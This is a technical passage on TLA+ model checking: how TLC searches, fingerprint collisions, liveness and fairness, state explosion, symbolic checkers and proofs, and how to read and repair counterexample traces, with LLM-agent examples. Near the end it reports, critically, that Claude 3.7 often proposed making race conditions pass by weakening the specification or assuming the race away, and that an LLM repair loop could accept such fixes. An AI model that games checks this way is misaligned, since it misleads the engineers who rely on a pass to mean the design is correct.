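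The convenience argument is reasonable when the question is about the rest of the system, but it gives no reason to believe that the review loop will end. If the question is whether the loop ends, it is better to change the design so that the assumption is unnecessary. For example, the third rejection could change the status to "escalated" and pass the draft to a person, and the requirement would be that the draft is eventually approved or escalated. Weak fairness on `Submit` and on the reviewer's whole step would then be enough, because the two agents only have to keep responding. A timeout that counts silence as a rejection could meet the fairness condition on the reviewer.

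### Claims about more than one behaviour

A TLA+ property concerns one behaviour at a time, so it cannot express that the reviewer approves 95 per cent of drafts. The only way Lamport knows to calculate such figures is to attach a probability to each step and analyse the result mathematically, usually for a simpler version of the system.

Many secrecy requirements compare behaviours. Suppose an agent can read a customer's private record and also writes a public summary. We could require the summary to be the same whatever the record contains. A single run cannot violate this requirement, since the summary might have been the same with any other record. A counterexample needs two runs with different records and different summaries. Researchers call such requirements *hyperproperties*. Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+, calls the inability to state them directly a fundamental limit of the language.

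A workaround called self-composition puts two copies of the system into one specification. Both copies receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and an ordinary invariant compares their outputs. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extended the technique to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all the security conditions of this kind that they had seen. Each state of the new model is a pair of old states, so a search of a million states can grow to as many as a trillion. If the model leaves a choice open, such as which of two wordings an LLM uses, the copies may produce different summaries without any leak, so the designer has to make their choices match or weaken the requirement.

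A claim that some path exists, such as "the user can still cancel", is not a property of a single behaviour either. A behaviour in which the user never cancels does not show that cancelling was impossible. The simplest such claim, that the model can reach a certain state, is still easy to check. To find out whether the model ever allows approval, the engineer has TLC check the invariant `status # "approved"`, where `#` means "is not equal to". If TLC reports a violation, approval is possible. Lamport recommends checks like this after a specification passes, in case it passed only because nothing interesting could happen.

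He also describes how to use strong fairness to check that a state always remains reachable. Fairness conditions of this kind are machine closed, so adding them does not change which states the system can reach. If P occurs infinitely often under strong fairness, there must be a path to P from every reachable state. This suggests a more modest reading of the reviewer example, in which the successful check under strong fairness shows that approval always remains possible in the model. That conclusion does not depend on how an actual LLM behaves.

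### Deadlines and clocks

"Eventually" sets no time limit. "The reviewer responds within an hour" does, and it is a safety property because once an hour has passed without a response, nothing later can repair the violation. To state it, the designer adds a variable such as `now` for the current time and an action that advances it. A minimum delay becomes a guard on the action that has to wait. For a maximum delay, the guard goes on the action that advances the clock, so that `now` cannot pass the deadline until the required step has occurred. This guard limits the specification to histories in which the system meets its deadlines, and does not mean that the program stops time.

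Michael Fischer's mutual exclusion algorithm needs both kinds of time limit. A process that finds a shared variable empty must write its own name there within δ seconds. It then waits at least ε seconds and enters the critical section only if its name is still there. If ε is larger than δ, any rival that also found the variable empty has written its name before the process checks, so the process will notice if its own name has been replaced. Without the time limits, two processes can enter the critical section together.

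Many systems with timeouts can be modeled without a clock. If a timeout only causes a program to resend a message, the designer can let the timeout happen at any moment and require that it eventually happen, because its exact timing affects performance but not correctness.

Where timing does affect correctness, an explicit clock makes the search larger. If time can take any real value, one state can have infinitely many successors, and TLC cannot list them. There may also be behaviours in which time advances by smaller and smaller amounts and never reaches the deadline. Whole-number ticks avoid both problems but add states. A clock that runs from 0 to 60 minutes has 61 values, so it can multiply the number of states by 61, and recorded start times can multiply it again. Lamport cites a result by Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli that allows coarser ticks for some systems that use time only for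 minimum and maximum delays. If every delay is a multiple of ten minutes, for example, ten-minute ticks are enough to check certain properties. He adds that the TLA+ tools were not designed for real-time systems, and that he knows of only one commercial system whose timing requirements engineers have checked with TLA.

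## How does an explicit-state model checker search, and what does a pass mean?

A model defines a graph. Each point is a state, and an arrow leads from one state to another if `Next` allows that step. To check an invariant, TLC starts from the initial states, follows every arrow, and tests each new state it reaches.

Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe the two data structures behind this search. The *seen set* records every state found so far, and the *queue* holds the states whose successors TLC has not yet generated. TLC's code still has a component for each, according to TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*. TLC tests the initial states, puts them in both structures, and then repeats these steps:

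1. Take the state at the front of the queue.
2. Generate every state that one step of `Next` can reach from it. If there are none, report a deadlock.
3. Discard any successor that is already in the seen set.
4. Test the invariants in each remaining successor, and stop with a counterexample trace if one fails.
5. Add the successors that pass to the seen set and to the back of the queue.

The search ends when the queue is empty. TLC adds new states to the back of the queue, so it reaches every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. This *breadth-first* order makes the first trace TLC finds as short as possible. Yu and colleagues guarantee this only for a single-threaded search, since multiple threads can explore states slightly out of order.

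Step 2 limits which specifications TLC can handle. A condition such as `x' > x` is mathematically valid, but TLC cannot list the infinitely many values that satisfy it. For each primed variable, TLC needs either an equation or a finite set of values to choose from. Even a finite set may be too large. For one specification of a processor's memory, TLC had to try every possible ordering relation on the requests so far. In reasonable time it could cover only two processors making one request each, but this was enough to expose an error.

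### The two agents by hand

Here is the whole search for the two agents that share a count, with no invariant to stop it early. The columns for A and B give each agent's `pc` and the value of its `local`. The states are numbered in the order TLC would find them if it tried A's steps before B's.

| State | Level | x | A | B | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | read, 0 | read, 0 | 2, 3 |
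| 2 | 2 | 0 | write, 0 | read, 0 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | read, 0 | write, 0 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | done, 0 | read, 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | write, 0 | write, 0 | 8, 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | read, 0 | done, 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | done, 0 | write, 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | done, 0 | write, 0 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | write, 0 | done, 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | write, 1 | done, 0 | 13 |
| 11 | 5 | 2 | done, 0 | done, 1 | 11 |
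| 12 | 5 | 1 | done, 0 | done, 0 | 12 |
| 13 | 5 | 2 | done, 1 | done, 0 | 13 |

Either agent can read first, which gives states 2 and 3. From state 2, A can write (state 4) or B can read (state 5). From state 3, A's read leads to state 5 again, so TLC discards the duplicate and keeps only state 6, the result of B's write. The five levels contain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3 states. TLC generates 18 states, the initial state plus one for each of the 17 arrows in the last column, and 13 of them are distinct.

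All four orders that lose an update end in state 12. If the configuration file lists the invariant `Correct`, TLC stops there, before generating state 13. An engineer can view a small graph in full by having TLC export it in the format of the drawing program GraphViz, as a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *TLC simulation mode* (2026) explains.

In states 11 to 13, the arrow back to the same state comes from the `Terminating` action. Without this action, TLC would find no successors in step 2 and would report a deadlock at state 11. The stuttering that `Spec` permits does not prevent this, because TLC generates successors from `Next` alone. *The Beginner's Guide to TLA+* (2023) instead uses the option `-deadlock` to turn off the deadlock check for a small program that stops after two steps.

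### Fingerprints and missed states

A state may contain long lists of messages, so keeping millions of complete states in the seen set would take a lot of memory. TLC stores only a *fingerprint* of each state in that set, a 64-bit number that it computes from the values of the variables. The queue still holds complete states.

Two different states can have the same fingerprint. If TLC has already stored one of them, it treats the other as already seen and discards it without checking the invariants or exploring the states that follow it. A collision can therefore hide a violation, although TLC may still reach those later states by another route.

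To estimate the risk, suppose that fingerprints behave like random numbers. Two given states then collide with probability 1/2^64. Among n states there are about n²/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one collision is about

n² / 2^65

In the mailing-list post *Collision probability of TLC state computation*, a user derives the exact chance of no collision as (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − (n − 1)/N), where N is 2^64. The approximation is very close until n reaches the billions. At 4.3 billion states, the exact chance of a collision is about 40 per cent. For the 7.7 million states in the largest protocol that Xia and colleagues checked, it is about 1.6 in a million.

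TLC prints its own estimate at the end of a run. Markus Kuppe, one of its developers, gives the formula in reply to a question from McCauliff (2019), in *Fingerprint collision probability*:

d × (g − d) / 2^64

Here g is the number of states generated and d is the number of distinct ones. The formula accounts for each state that TLC could have discarded by mistake. TLC discarded g − d states as already seen, and each had at most a d/2^64 chance of accidentally matching a stored fingerprint.

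The first formula uses only the number of distinct states, d, while TLC's also uses the number generated during the run, g. The two give the same estimate when g is 1.5 times d. If TLC generated each of the 7.7 million states three times on average, its estimate would be 6.4 in a million, four times the first figure. For the program in the *Beginner's Guide*, TLC generated 2,001 states, all distinct, and gave an estimate of zero, which is correct because it had discarded no states.

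Both formulas assume random fingerprints. To check that assumption, TLC prints a second estimate based on the closest pair of fingerprints it stored. The estimated collision probabilities are usually tiny. In *Fingerprint collision*, reddy (2025) asked about a calculated probability of 1.2 × 10^-14, and another user replied that this was effectively impossible. Anyone still concerned can follow Kuppe's advice and repeat the run with a different seed for the fingerprint function, since the same two states are then very unlikely to collide again.

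### Finding failures that never end

Only an infinite behaviour can violate a liveness property, so TLC cannot find a violation by checking states one at a time. In a finite state graph, an infinite behaviour must revisit some states. If a violation exists, there is therefore one that consists of a path from an initial state followed by a cycle that repeats forever.

When Yu and colleagues introduced TLC, it could not check liveness. In the slides *TLA+*, Kuppe (2023) describes the later method as a search for strongly connected components. These are groups of states in which every state can reach every other, so any cycle lies inside one of them.

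The checker searches for a behaviour that satisfies the negation of the property, since any such behaviour is a counterexample. The negation of `P ~> Q` is that P holds at some moment and Q does not hold then or later. The checker pairs each state with a marker that records whether that moment has come. Any state is allowed before that moment, but only states without Q are allowed from then on. The combined graph is at most twice as large as the original. A reachable cycle after the marker changes is a violation only if it also satisfies the specification's fairness conditions.

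The writer and reviewer example shows how fairness eliminates cycles. A behavior violates `<>(status = "approved")` if the status is never "approved". Such a behavior has only two states available, "writing" and "submitted", and can continue forever in three ways.

| Endless behaviour | Weak fairness on `Submit` | Weak fairness on `Approve` | Strong fairness on `Approve` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at "writing" | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
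| Stays at "submitted" | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Alternates between them | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

Weak fairness on both actions rules out every cycle except the alternating one, which TLC reports. Strong fairness on `Approve` rules out that cycle too, so the property passes.

Liveness checking takes more memory and time because TLC must store the arrows between states as well as the fingerprints, and it periodically repeats the search for cycles as the graph grows. TLC can also spread a search over a network of computers, but Kuppe notes that it cannot check liveness in that mode.

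### State explosion

Dining philosophers is a standard exercise in concurrency. The philosophers sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. In the versions that Xia and colleagues checked, TLC found these numbers of states:

| Philosophers | Distinct states |
|---|---|
| 3 | 336 |
| 5 | about 17,000 |
| 7 | about 867,000 |

The counts Xia and colleagues report grow about sevenfold with each added philosopher, although they attribute the growth to a factor of two per philosopher. Powers of seven give 343, 16,807 and 823,543 for three, five and seven philosophers, which is close to the reported count in every row.

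Faster computers postpone the problem. In 1999, TLC took 7.5 hours to check a model with about 12 million states on a two-processor workstation. It later took 45 seconds to check the 7.7 million states of Xia and colleagues' largest protocol. At that speed, with the same sevenfold growth, ten philosophers would take about half an hour and fifteen would take 320 days. TLC can move its data to disk when memory runs out, but *TLC Model Checker*, a guide to how TLC works, says this slows it significantly. The guide also mentions one run that lasted several weeks.

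#### Bounds and constraints

The usual remedy is to check a smaller model. The engineer chooses small constants and, where a quantity could grow without limit, adds a *state constraint*, as Lamport did for the alternating bit protocol. *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (Konnov, Kuppe and Merz, 2022) does both for a system in which nodes send one another work and a detector must announce when all the work is finished. The constraint allows at most three waiting messages per node, so each node has four possible message counts and is either active or idle, which makes eight combinations. Four nodes gave 4,097 states, which is 8^4 plus one for the state after the announcement. Six nodes gave 262,145, which is 8^6 plus one.

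TLC generates no successors from a state that breaks the constraint, so it skips any behavior beyond that state without warning. Xia and colleagues avoid this by stating their limits on message queues as invariants, so the check fails if a protocol exceeds a limit.

A constraint can also make a false liveness property pass. Suppose a specification has an agent that retries a failing tool call forever and counts its attempts, with weak fairness on retrying. The property that the agent eventually gives up is false. But if a constraint stops the search at five attempts, the only infinite behaviours left are those in which the count stops changing. In each of these, a retry stays enabled but never occurs again, so the fairness condition rules them all out and TLC finds no violation.

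#### Symmetry

The two agents in the counter are interchangeable. Swapping their names turns state 2 into state 3, 4 into 6, 7 into 10, 8 into 9, and 11 into 13. If the engineer declares this symmetry, TLC keeps one state from each pair, reducing the thirteen states to eight. Declaring symmetry can reduce the number of states by a factor approaching n! for n interchangeable agents. The philosophers are not fully interchangeable, because two who swapped seats would need different forks.

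Merging symmetric states is safe for an invariant that treats all agents alike, since the mirror image of a bad state is also bad, but it is not safe for liveness. Suppose agents A and B alternate turns forever. Under symmetry, "A's turn" and "B's turn" become a single state with an arrow to itself, as though A kept the turn. The checker then reports a false violation of the property that each agent gets infinitely many turns, and wrongly passes the property that the turn eventually settles on one agent. According to Kuppe's slides, TLC's liveness checking does not support symmetry, and an attempt to add it missed violations and was abandoned.

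#### Partial-order reduction and SPIN

When two steps affect different data, doing them in either order leads to the same state, so trying one order may be enough. This is called *partial-order reduction*. For example, three agents that each take ten steps have 1,331 combinations of positions. If the agents never touch the same data and the requirement concerns only the end result, it is enough to check a single order, which passes through 31 states.

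SPIN, the explicit-state checker from Bell Labs, uses this reduction. Stephan Merz tried a similar method in TLC without much success. According to Kuppe, this is because SPIN's models take small steps, like those of a program, while a TLA+ action usually does more at once. Large actions are more likely to share data, so the checker can skip fewer orders. He considers it an open question whether detecting independent steps during the search would work better.

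SPIN also generates successor states much faster than TLC. Kuppe estimates that TLC is more than 100 times slower at this because it interprets the formulas each time it needs them. In a comparison he ran with Gerard Holzmann, SPIN's creator, TLC gained more than SPIN from additional processor cores. Yu and colleagues accepted a slower checker from the start because they wanted engineers to write specifications in a language rich enough for real designs and check them without translating them into something simpler.

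#### Random simulation

When a model is too large to search completely, TLC can follow randomly chosen behaviours instead. Kuppe describes an error in the Confidential Consortium Framework, a Microsoft system for confidential computing, that allowed two leaders at once. Breadth-first search found it after two days on a powerful machine. Random exploration found it independently in about ten minutes, after engineers had made failures less likely and started the runs from a random selection of reachable states. The random trace had 89 states, and the breadth-first trace had 29. A simulation that finds no error gives no assurance about the behaviours it did not try.

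### Apalache and TLAPS

Apalache, the symbolic checker for TLA+, uses the solver Z3 to search for a violation within a chosen number of steps, k. With the same four nodes, Konnov and colleagues used it to check the invariants for up to ten steps in less than a minute. They did not have to limit the number of messages, because Z3 can handle integers of any size. Adding nodes or steps slowed the checker considerably. A pass covers only the first k steps, so a ten-step search would have missed the Microsoft error, whose shortest trace was 29 states long.

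Apalache can remove the limit on steps if the engineer supplies an *inductive invariant*. This is a condition that is true at the start and remains true after any step from any state where it holds, so it is always true.

Most requirements are not inductive as they stand. In the simpler specification of the two agents, where each adds one to the count in a single step, the requirement is that the count equals 2 when both have finished. A state where one agent has finished and the count is 7 meets this requirement because the other agent is still working, but the next step makes the count 8 with both finished. The real system never reaches that state, but the check still includes it. The solution is to use a stronger condition, that the count always equals the number of finished agents. This condition excludes the unreachable state and remains true after every step.

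Konnov and colleagues confirmed an inductive invariant for 100 nodes in 20 seconds. Even with the limit of three messages, that model would have about 10^90 states. They warn that a useful invariant is often harder to find than in this example. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) presents a tool that searches for invariants automatically, using both TLC and Apalache.

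The TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) removes the limit on nodes as well. The engineer writes a proof as a series of steps, and TLAPS passes each one to automatic provers. For an inductive invariant, the main steps are to prove that it holds initially and that `Next` preserves it. The proof effort does not depend on the number of states.

| Method | What success covers | What the engineer supplies |
|---|---|---|
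| TLC | Every reachable state of one bounded model | Constants and any constraints |
| Apalache, bounded search | Behaviours of up to k steps with fixed constants | Types, constants and k |
| Apalache, inductive invariant | Behaviours of any length with fixed constants | Types, constants and an inductive invariant |
| TLAPS | Behaviours of any length with any permitted constants | An inductive invariant and a proof |

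These methods are mainly useful for safety. Kuppe's 2023 slides list liveness among the things that Apalache could not check.

### What a pass means

When TLC finishes without an error, it has found no violation of the listed properties in this model within these bounds. For an invariant, this means TLC has checked every reachable state within the bounds, barring an unlikely fingerprint collision. A test suite cannot offer that coverage, but the pass still does not cover a fourth agent if the model has three, a crash that `Next` does not include, or a requirement that nobody wrote down.

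Whether to trust small bounds depends on how large a system must be before its errors appear. *Practical TLA+ for Concurrent and Distributed Systems*, lecture slides by Loncaric, an engineer at Oracle, cites the *small scope hypothesis*, which holds that small inputs or short traces are enough to reveal almost all bugs. There is good reason to expect this of ordering errors, because a particular failure often involves only a few agents, even when a hundred may interact in complicated ways. A lost update, for example, needs only two agents, and adding more does not change how it happens.

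The hypothesis is an observation about typical bugs, and it has exceptions. The fall in the shared count, for example, takes at least three agents. Loncaric gives a far more extreme exception. Researchers who verified TimSort, a sorting routine in Java's standard library, found that an internal limit of 40 was too low, but the failing case they describe needs an input of 67,108,864 elements, far more than any explicit-state search could handle. Loncaric admits that it is never clear how big a model needs to be, and asks whether three participants are enough, or five, or a hundred.

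Small bounds are therefore most convincing when the feared error is a bad order of steps among a few similar participants, and much less so when the error depends on a quantity, such as a buffer's capacity or the number of retries before a timeout. In the second case, the designer should make the quantity a constant and shrink it with the rest of the model so that TLC can reach the limit. Running the check again with one more agent is also worthwhile, because a new violation shows that the old bound was too small, though a pass still leaves the next size up unchecked. Loncaric's team at Oracle relies mostly on model checking and rarely writes a machine-checked proof unless the system is important enough and model checking is not enough.

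## How is a counterexample trace produced and read?

When TLC reaches a state that breaks an invariant, it has not kept the full sequence of states that led there. The seen set holds only fingerprints, and a fingerprint cannot be turned back into the values of the variables. TLC therefore stores with each fingerprint what Yu and colleagues describe as a pointer to the state's predecessor, the state from which TLC first reached it. Initial states have no predecessor.

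In the search table for the two agents, state 12 violates `Correct`. Following the predecessor pointers back from state 12 and reversing the order gives the path 1, 2, 5, 8, 12. This path contains only the states' fingerprints, so TLC runs a second, guided search to recover their values. It generates the initial states and keeps the one that matches the first fingerprint. It then generates that state's successors, keeps the one that matches the next fingerprint, and repeats this step until it reaches the end of the path. The search is quick because TLC generates successors only for states on the path, and in this example it generates seven successors.

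Later versions of TLC write the predecessor records to disk during the search and read them back only after a violation, according to *TLC Model Checker*. A PlusCal model of the whole procedure, *TLC Model Checking spec for safety checking* (2019), includes the backward walk. One of its comments corrects a bug in an earlier version, where the loop over the initial states tested the first one every time.

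TLC searches breadth-first, so it first reaches each state by a shortest route, and the stored predecessors preserve that route in the trace. With several worker threads, the trace can be longer than necessary. For example, a state may be reachable in three steps by one route and four by another. If the worker on the shorter route is slow, another worker may reach the state first by the longer route, and TLC keeps the predecessor from that route. Yu and colleagues thought it would be easy to restore the guarantee of a shortest trace if longer traces became a practical problem. An engineer who suspects that a trace is too long can rerun TLC with one worker.

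### Three shapes of trace

| What failed | How the trace ends |
|---|---|
| An invariant | In a state that breaks it |
| The deadlock check | In a state with no successor |
| A liveness property | In a loop, or in endless stuttering |

The last state of a deadlock trace may look harmless, since no value in it has to be wrong. The reader has to find the guard that blocks each action. For two agents that each need the same two locks, the trace has three states: the start, A holding one lock, and A and B holding one lock each. Each agent's next action then requires the lock that the other holds.

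A liveness trace has to represent an infinite behaviour, so TLC prints a path followed by a loop. Stephan Merz (2020) calls this shape a lasso in *Model Checking the Bakery Algorithm*. The last line reads either "Back to state" with a number, or "Stuttering", which means the last state repeats for ever.

Beginners often overlook that line. In *TLC reports that "temporal properties were violated"*, Francisco (2025) posted a trace from a water-jug puzzle. The trace had one step, filling the small jug, and he could not see what it violated. Hillel Wayne asked whether the trace ended by going back to step 1 or by stuttering. Wayne explained that one possible violation was to fill a jug, empty it, and fill it again forever.

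Liveness traces are not always the shortest possible, because TLC finds them by searching for strongly connected components. In *Temporal property unexpectedly fails*, Nikitin (2025) asked about a trace that ended in stuttering, and Merz replied that a minimal trace would have stuttered in the initial state without taking any steps. The steps before the loop may therefore have nothing to do with the failure. In *When TLC error trace send with stuttering*, david (2019) concluded after a similar explanation that he had been reading too much into such traces.

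### Reading the two-agent trace

With `Correct` added to the module and listed as an invariant, TLC prints this for the two agents:

```
Error: Invariant Correct is violated.
Error: The behavior up to this point is:
State 1: <Initial predicate>
/\ x = 0
/\ local = [A |-> 0, B |-> 0]
/\ pc = [A |-> "read", B |-> "read"]

State 2: <Read line 11, col 12 to line 14, col 25 of module Counter>
/\ x = 0
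/\ local = [A |-> 0, B |-> 0]
/\ pc = [A |-> "write", B |-> "read"]

State 3: <Read line 11, col 12 to line 14, col 25 of module Counter>
/\ x = 0
/\ local = [A |-> 0, B |-> 0]
/\ pc = [A |-> "write", B |-> "write"]

State 4: <Write line 16, col 13 to line 19, col 30 of module Counter>
/\ x = 1
/\ local = [A |-> 0, B |-> 0]
/\ pc = [A |-> "done", B |-> "write"]

State 5: <Write line 16, col 13 to line 19, col 30 of module Counter>
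/\ x = 1
/\ local = [A |-> 0, B |-> 0]
/\ pc = [A |-> "done", B |-> "done"]
```

The text in angle brackets names the action that produced the state and gives its place in the module.

The trace is easier to read starting from the end, with the condition that failed. `Correct` requires `x = 2` if every agent is done, but in state 5 both agents are done and `x` is 1.

The next job is to note what changed at each step.

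| Step | Action | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | A reads | A's `pc` |
| 2 to 3 | B reads | B's `pc` |
| 3 to 4 | A writes | `x` and A's `pc` |
| 4 to 5 | B writes | B's `pc` |

B's write should have raised the count, but `x` is missing from the last row because B wrote 1 over an existing 1. The reads also leave `local` unchanged, but only because each agent copied a 0 over an existing 0. A list of changes is therefore most useful when the reader compares it with the changes each action should make.

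Last, the reader looks for the first step that makes failure unavoidable. Here it is B's read, two steps before the invariant fails. In state 2, before that read, A could still write first, and the count would end at 2. In state 3, after the read, both agents hold 0, so both will write 1 in either order.

TLC can confirm this. The engineer makes state 3 the initial state and checks the invariant that the agents never finish with a count of 2. The check passes, so no run from state 3 ends with the correct count. The same check fails from state 2, and TLC returns a successful run as the counterexample.

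This procedure also works on long traces. If no good outcome is reachable from one state of a trace, none is reachable from any later state, so the engineer can find the decisive step by binary search. TLC has produced a 35-step trace for an error in DynamoDB and a 97-step trace for a deadlock between LLM agents. Seven checks would be enough to find the decisive step in the 97-step trace.

*tla-mcp*, a tool that lets LLM agents run a TLA+ checker, comes with the advice that bugs are usually in the last transition of a trace. The last transition is a reasonable place to start, but here it is B's write, which does exactly what it did in the orders that succeed.

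### Repairing the design

Since B's read makes the failure unavoidable, a repair can either prevent that read or make it harmless. A lock prevents it. The alternative is to let a write succeed only if the count still equals the number the agent read, and otherwise to send the agent back to read again:

```
Write(a) == /\ pc[a] = "write"
            /\ x = local[a]
            /\ x' = local[a] + 1
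            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "done"]
            /\ UNCHANGED local

Retry(a) == /\ pc[a] = "write"
            /\ x # local[a]
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "read"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<x, local>>
```

`Next` also needs `Retry(a)` as a third possibility. Programmers call this kind of write *compare-and-swap*.

The repair changes only two transitions in the earlier search table. In state 8, A has finished and B holds an outdated 0. B's write used to lead to state 12. Now B can only retry, which leads to state 4, where A has finished and B has yet to read. State 9 is the same with A and B swapped, and its retry leads to state 6. State 12 is now unreachable, which leaves the other twelve states. TLC generates 17 states, 12 of them distinct, and reports no violation.

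The agents also still finish if the fairness condition covers `Retry` as well as `Read` and `Write`. An agent retries only if another agent has written since its last read, and each agent writes once, so with n agents, none retries more than n − 1 times. For LLM agents, though, every retry may require another generation phase.

The repair depends on two assumptions about the real system. The first is that the comparison and the write happen in a single step. If the code compares first and writes later, both agents can pass the comparison before either writes, and TLC would find a seven-state trace to the same wrong count. The October 2025 outage at AWS involved such a gap, between checking that a plan was newer and applying it. The second assumption is that an unchanged value means nobody has written. This holds for a count that only goes up. A file that one agent edits and another restores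 would pass the comparison, so the agents should compare version numbers instead.

### A trace that loops

For the writer and reviewer, with weak fairness on `Submit` and `Approve`, the requirement `<>(status = "approved")` fails. TLC reports the violation and prints this trace, shown here without the source locations:

```
State 1: <Initial predicate>
status = "writing"

State 2: <Submit>
status = "submitted"

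Back to state 1: <SendBack>
```

In this trace, the engineer can look for an action that becomes possible somewhere in the loop but never occurs. Here that action is `Approve`, which is possible in state 2. No step makes failure unavoidable, because approval is still possible every time the draft reaches the reviewer. The engineer can then decide whether to assume strong fairness for `Approve` or change the design.

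A trace that ends in stuttering usually means that a fairness condition is missing. In *Interactive Microwave*, a browser demonstration for students, a microwave starts heating and never stops. This violates the property that heating eventually ends, but nothing in the specification requires another step.

### Is the design, the property or the model wrong?

A trace proves only that the specification allows behavior that violates the property. To find the fault, the engineer can first check whether the real system could take these steps in this order. If it could not, the model is wrong. For example, with the earlier model that marks a crashed agent as finished, TLC may report that both agents finished with a count of 1 when one of them crashed and never finished.

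The limits set on the model can also cause a counterexample. In *State-constraints and liveness*, Newcombe (2012) had TLC check that one condition always leads to another. The counterexamples ended in stuttering before the second condition could occur, and he attributed this to his state constraint cutting the behaviours short. If raising the limit moves the end of the trace, the limit is probably the cause.

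If the real system could take the steps in a trace, the engineer then decides whether the outcome is bad. `Correct` requires a count of 2, which is right for two agents. If the engineer adds a third agent to the repaired model, TLC reports a seven-state trace in which all three finish and the count is 3. The design is working correctly here, but the property is wrong because it should compare the count with the number of agents.

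Nikitin's trace involved a similar mistake. He read his property, `[]<><<state = "completed">>_vars`, as requiring that the state be "completed" *or* that the variables change. The notation requires both, infinitely often, so no system that completes its work and then stops can satisfy it, even with the fairness condition that Merz advised him to add.

If the steps in the trace are possible and the outcome is bad, the design is wrong, and editing the specification just so that TLC reports no error does not fix it. In *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), in his newsletter Computer Things, Wayne reports that Claude 3.7, an LLM from Anthropic, often proposed fixing race conditions by changing the specification to permit the race or by adding a constraint that the race does not happen. Wayne objects that races happen when there is no coordination, so the specification has to include the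 mechanism that prevents them.

For the two agents, the second kind of false repair could be one extra line in `Read`:

```
/\ \A b \in Agents : pc[b] # "write"
```

Now no agent can read while another is waiting to write, and `Correct` passes. But the line lets each agent see the other's private progress, which nothing in the real system provides. A lock would have the same effect, but it would have to appear in the model as a variable that agents take and release.

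### Passes that mean nothing

A model can also pass *vacuously*, meaning that the behavior the property is meant to check never occurs. Suppose the engineer types `pc[a] = "Write"` with a capital letter in the original `Write` action. `pc[a]` never has that value, so no agent ever writes. TLC would normally report a deadlock once both agents had read. If the engineer has switched off the deadlock check, TLC finds four states instead of thirteen, and `Correct` holds in all of them because no agent is ever done. A property of the form `P ~> Q` also passes vacuously if `P` is never true.

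Coverage reports expose many of these cases by counting the states each action produced. *The TLA+ Toolbox* (Kuppe, Lamport and Ricketts, 2019) describes a profiler in the Toolbox, the desktop editor for TLA+. The profiler outlines in red any action that is never enabled. In the paper's example, TLC tested 153 times whether one action was possible, and the action produced no states. Its guard required a `pc` value that no other action set. Kuppe and colleagues conclude that either the specification contains an error or the user can delete the action.

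The counts can also reveal the opposite mistake, an action that is enabled too often. Another action in the same example produced 87 states, of which only 29 were distinct. Its guard omitted `pc`, so the action could repeat after it should have finished. This violated no safety property, but it made TLC do unnecessary work.

A count of zero for an action is not always an error. With only one agent, `Retry` never occurs because no other agent can change the count. Checking a model with more agents would show whether `Retry` works.

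Deliberately false invariants, like the earlier claim that the draft is never approved, test for something more specific. For the two agents, the claim could be that they never finish:

```
NeverFinish == ~(\A a \in Agents : pc[a] = "done")
```

TLC should report a violation. It reports none in the model with the capital letter, so the earlier pass was meaningless. To check that the repaired model exercises `Retry`, the engineer can claim that an agent about to write always holds the current count. TLC should refute this with a four-state trace in which both agents read and then A writes, leaving B with an outdated count.

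These checks show that the model reaches the interesting states, but the property might still be too weak to detect a fault in them. The engineer can test the property by planting a bug. If they delete the line `x = local[a]` from the repaired `Write`, TLC should return the five-state trace again. If the model passes instead, `Correct` does not detect lost updates. One planted bug tests only one kind of fault, so it is worth planting one for each failure the property is supposed to catch.

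### Tools for exploring traces

A plain-text trace is adequate for five states and three variables but tiring to read for fifty states and a dozen variables. The Toolbox's Trace Explorer colours the variables that changed at each step and links each state to the action that produced it. Kuppe and colleagues report that the Trace Explorer can handle traces with thousands of states.

It can also evaluate an extra expression in every state of a trace. For the two agents, a useful one asks whether anyone is about to write with an outdated number:

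```
\E a \in Agents : pc[a] = "write" /\ local[a] # x
```

This expression is false in the first three states, true in state 4, and false in state 5. On a long trace, such an expression helps the reader find the few states that matter. Expressions can also compare values from different states, because the Toolbox makes the whole trace available as a sequence.

A trace shows only one history, and readers often want to know what else could have happened. The web explorer for TLA+ lets them choose an enabled action, see the resulting state, and go back to try another. For example, they could follow the two-agent trace to state 2, let A write instead of letting B read, and see the count end correctly. The documentation page *TLA+ Web Explorer* says the tool interprets specifications in the browser and is probably much slower than TLC, since it doesn't aim for fast checking. The evidence for its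 usefulness is informal. In *Exploring the NaiadClock TLA+ model in TLA-Web* (2024), a user who had modelled MongoDB protocols with the tool found it very useful for understanding their behaviour, and then tried it on someone else's specification.

*tla-mcp* has a similar feature for LLM agents. An agent lists the steps it expects, and the tool either returns the state after each one or stops at the first impossible step and lists the actions that were available. Its instructions also tell agents to treat a search that hit a limit as inconclusive, not as a pass.

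LLMs can also summarise traces. Wayne found that Claude 3.7 accurately explained traces of more than 20 steps and could reduce ten steps of internal detail to one sentence. He expected to keep using it for this. He gives no error rate, and newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7.

*ModelWisdom* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph viewer with an LLM. It colours the states that violate a property, shows which property each one breaks, and opens the relevant line of TLA+ when the user clicks an arrow. Users can fold away parts of the graph, and the tool draws only the part they are exploring. For explanations, it gives the LLM the specification and a summary of the graph, including its initial states, final states and cycles. For repairs, it sends the LLM the error message and can repeat the editing and checking until TLC finds no errors or the attempts run out.

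Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on one small example, a version of the puzzle about black and white beans in a can. They planted a bug by changing a 2 to a 1, so that drawing two white beans removed only one from the can. The tool highlighted the violation, and the LLM restored the 2. They report no user study and no measurements of repair success or time saved. The repair loop stops as soon as TLC finds no errors, so by itself it would accept a fix that permits the race or assumes it cannot happen.

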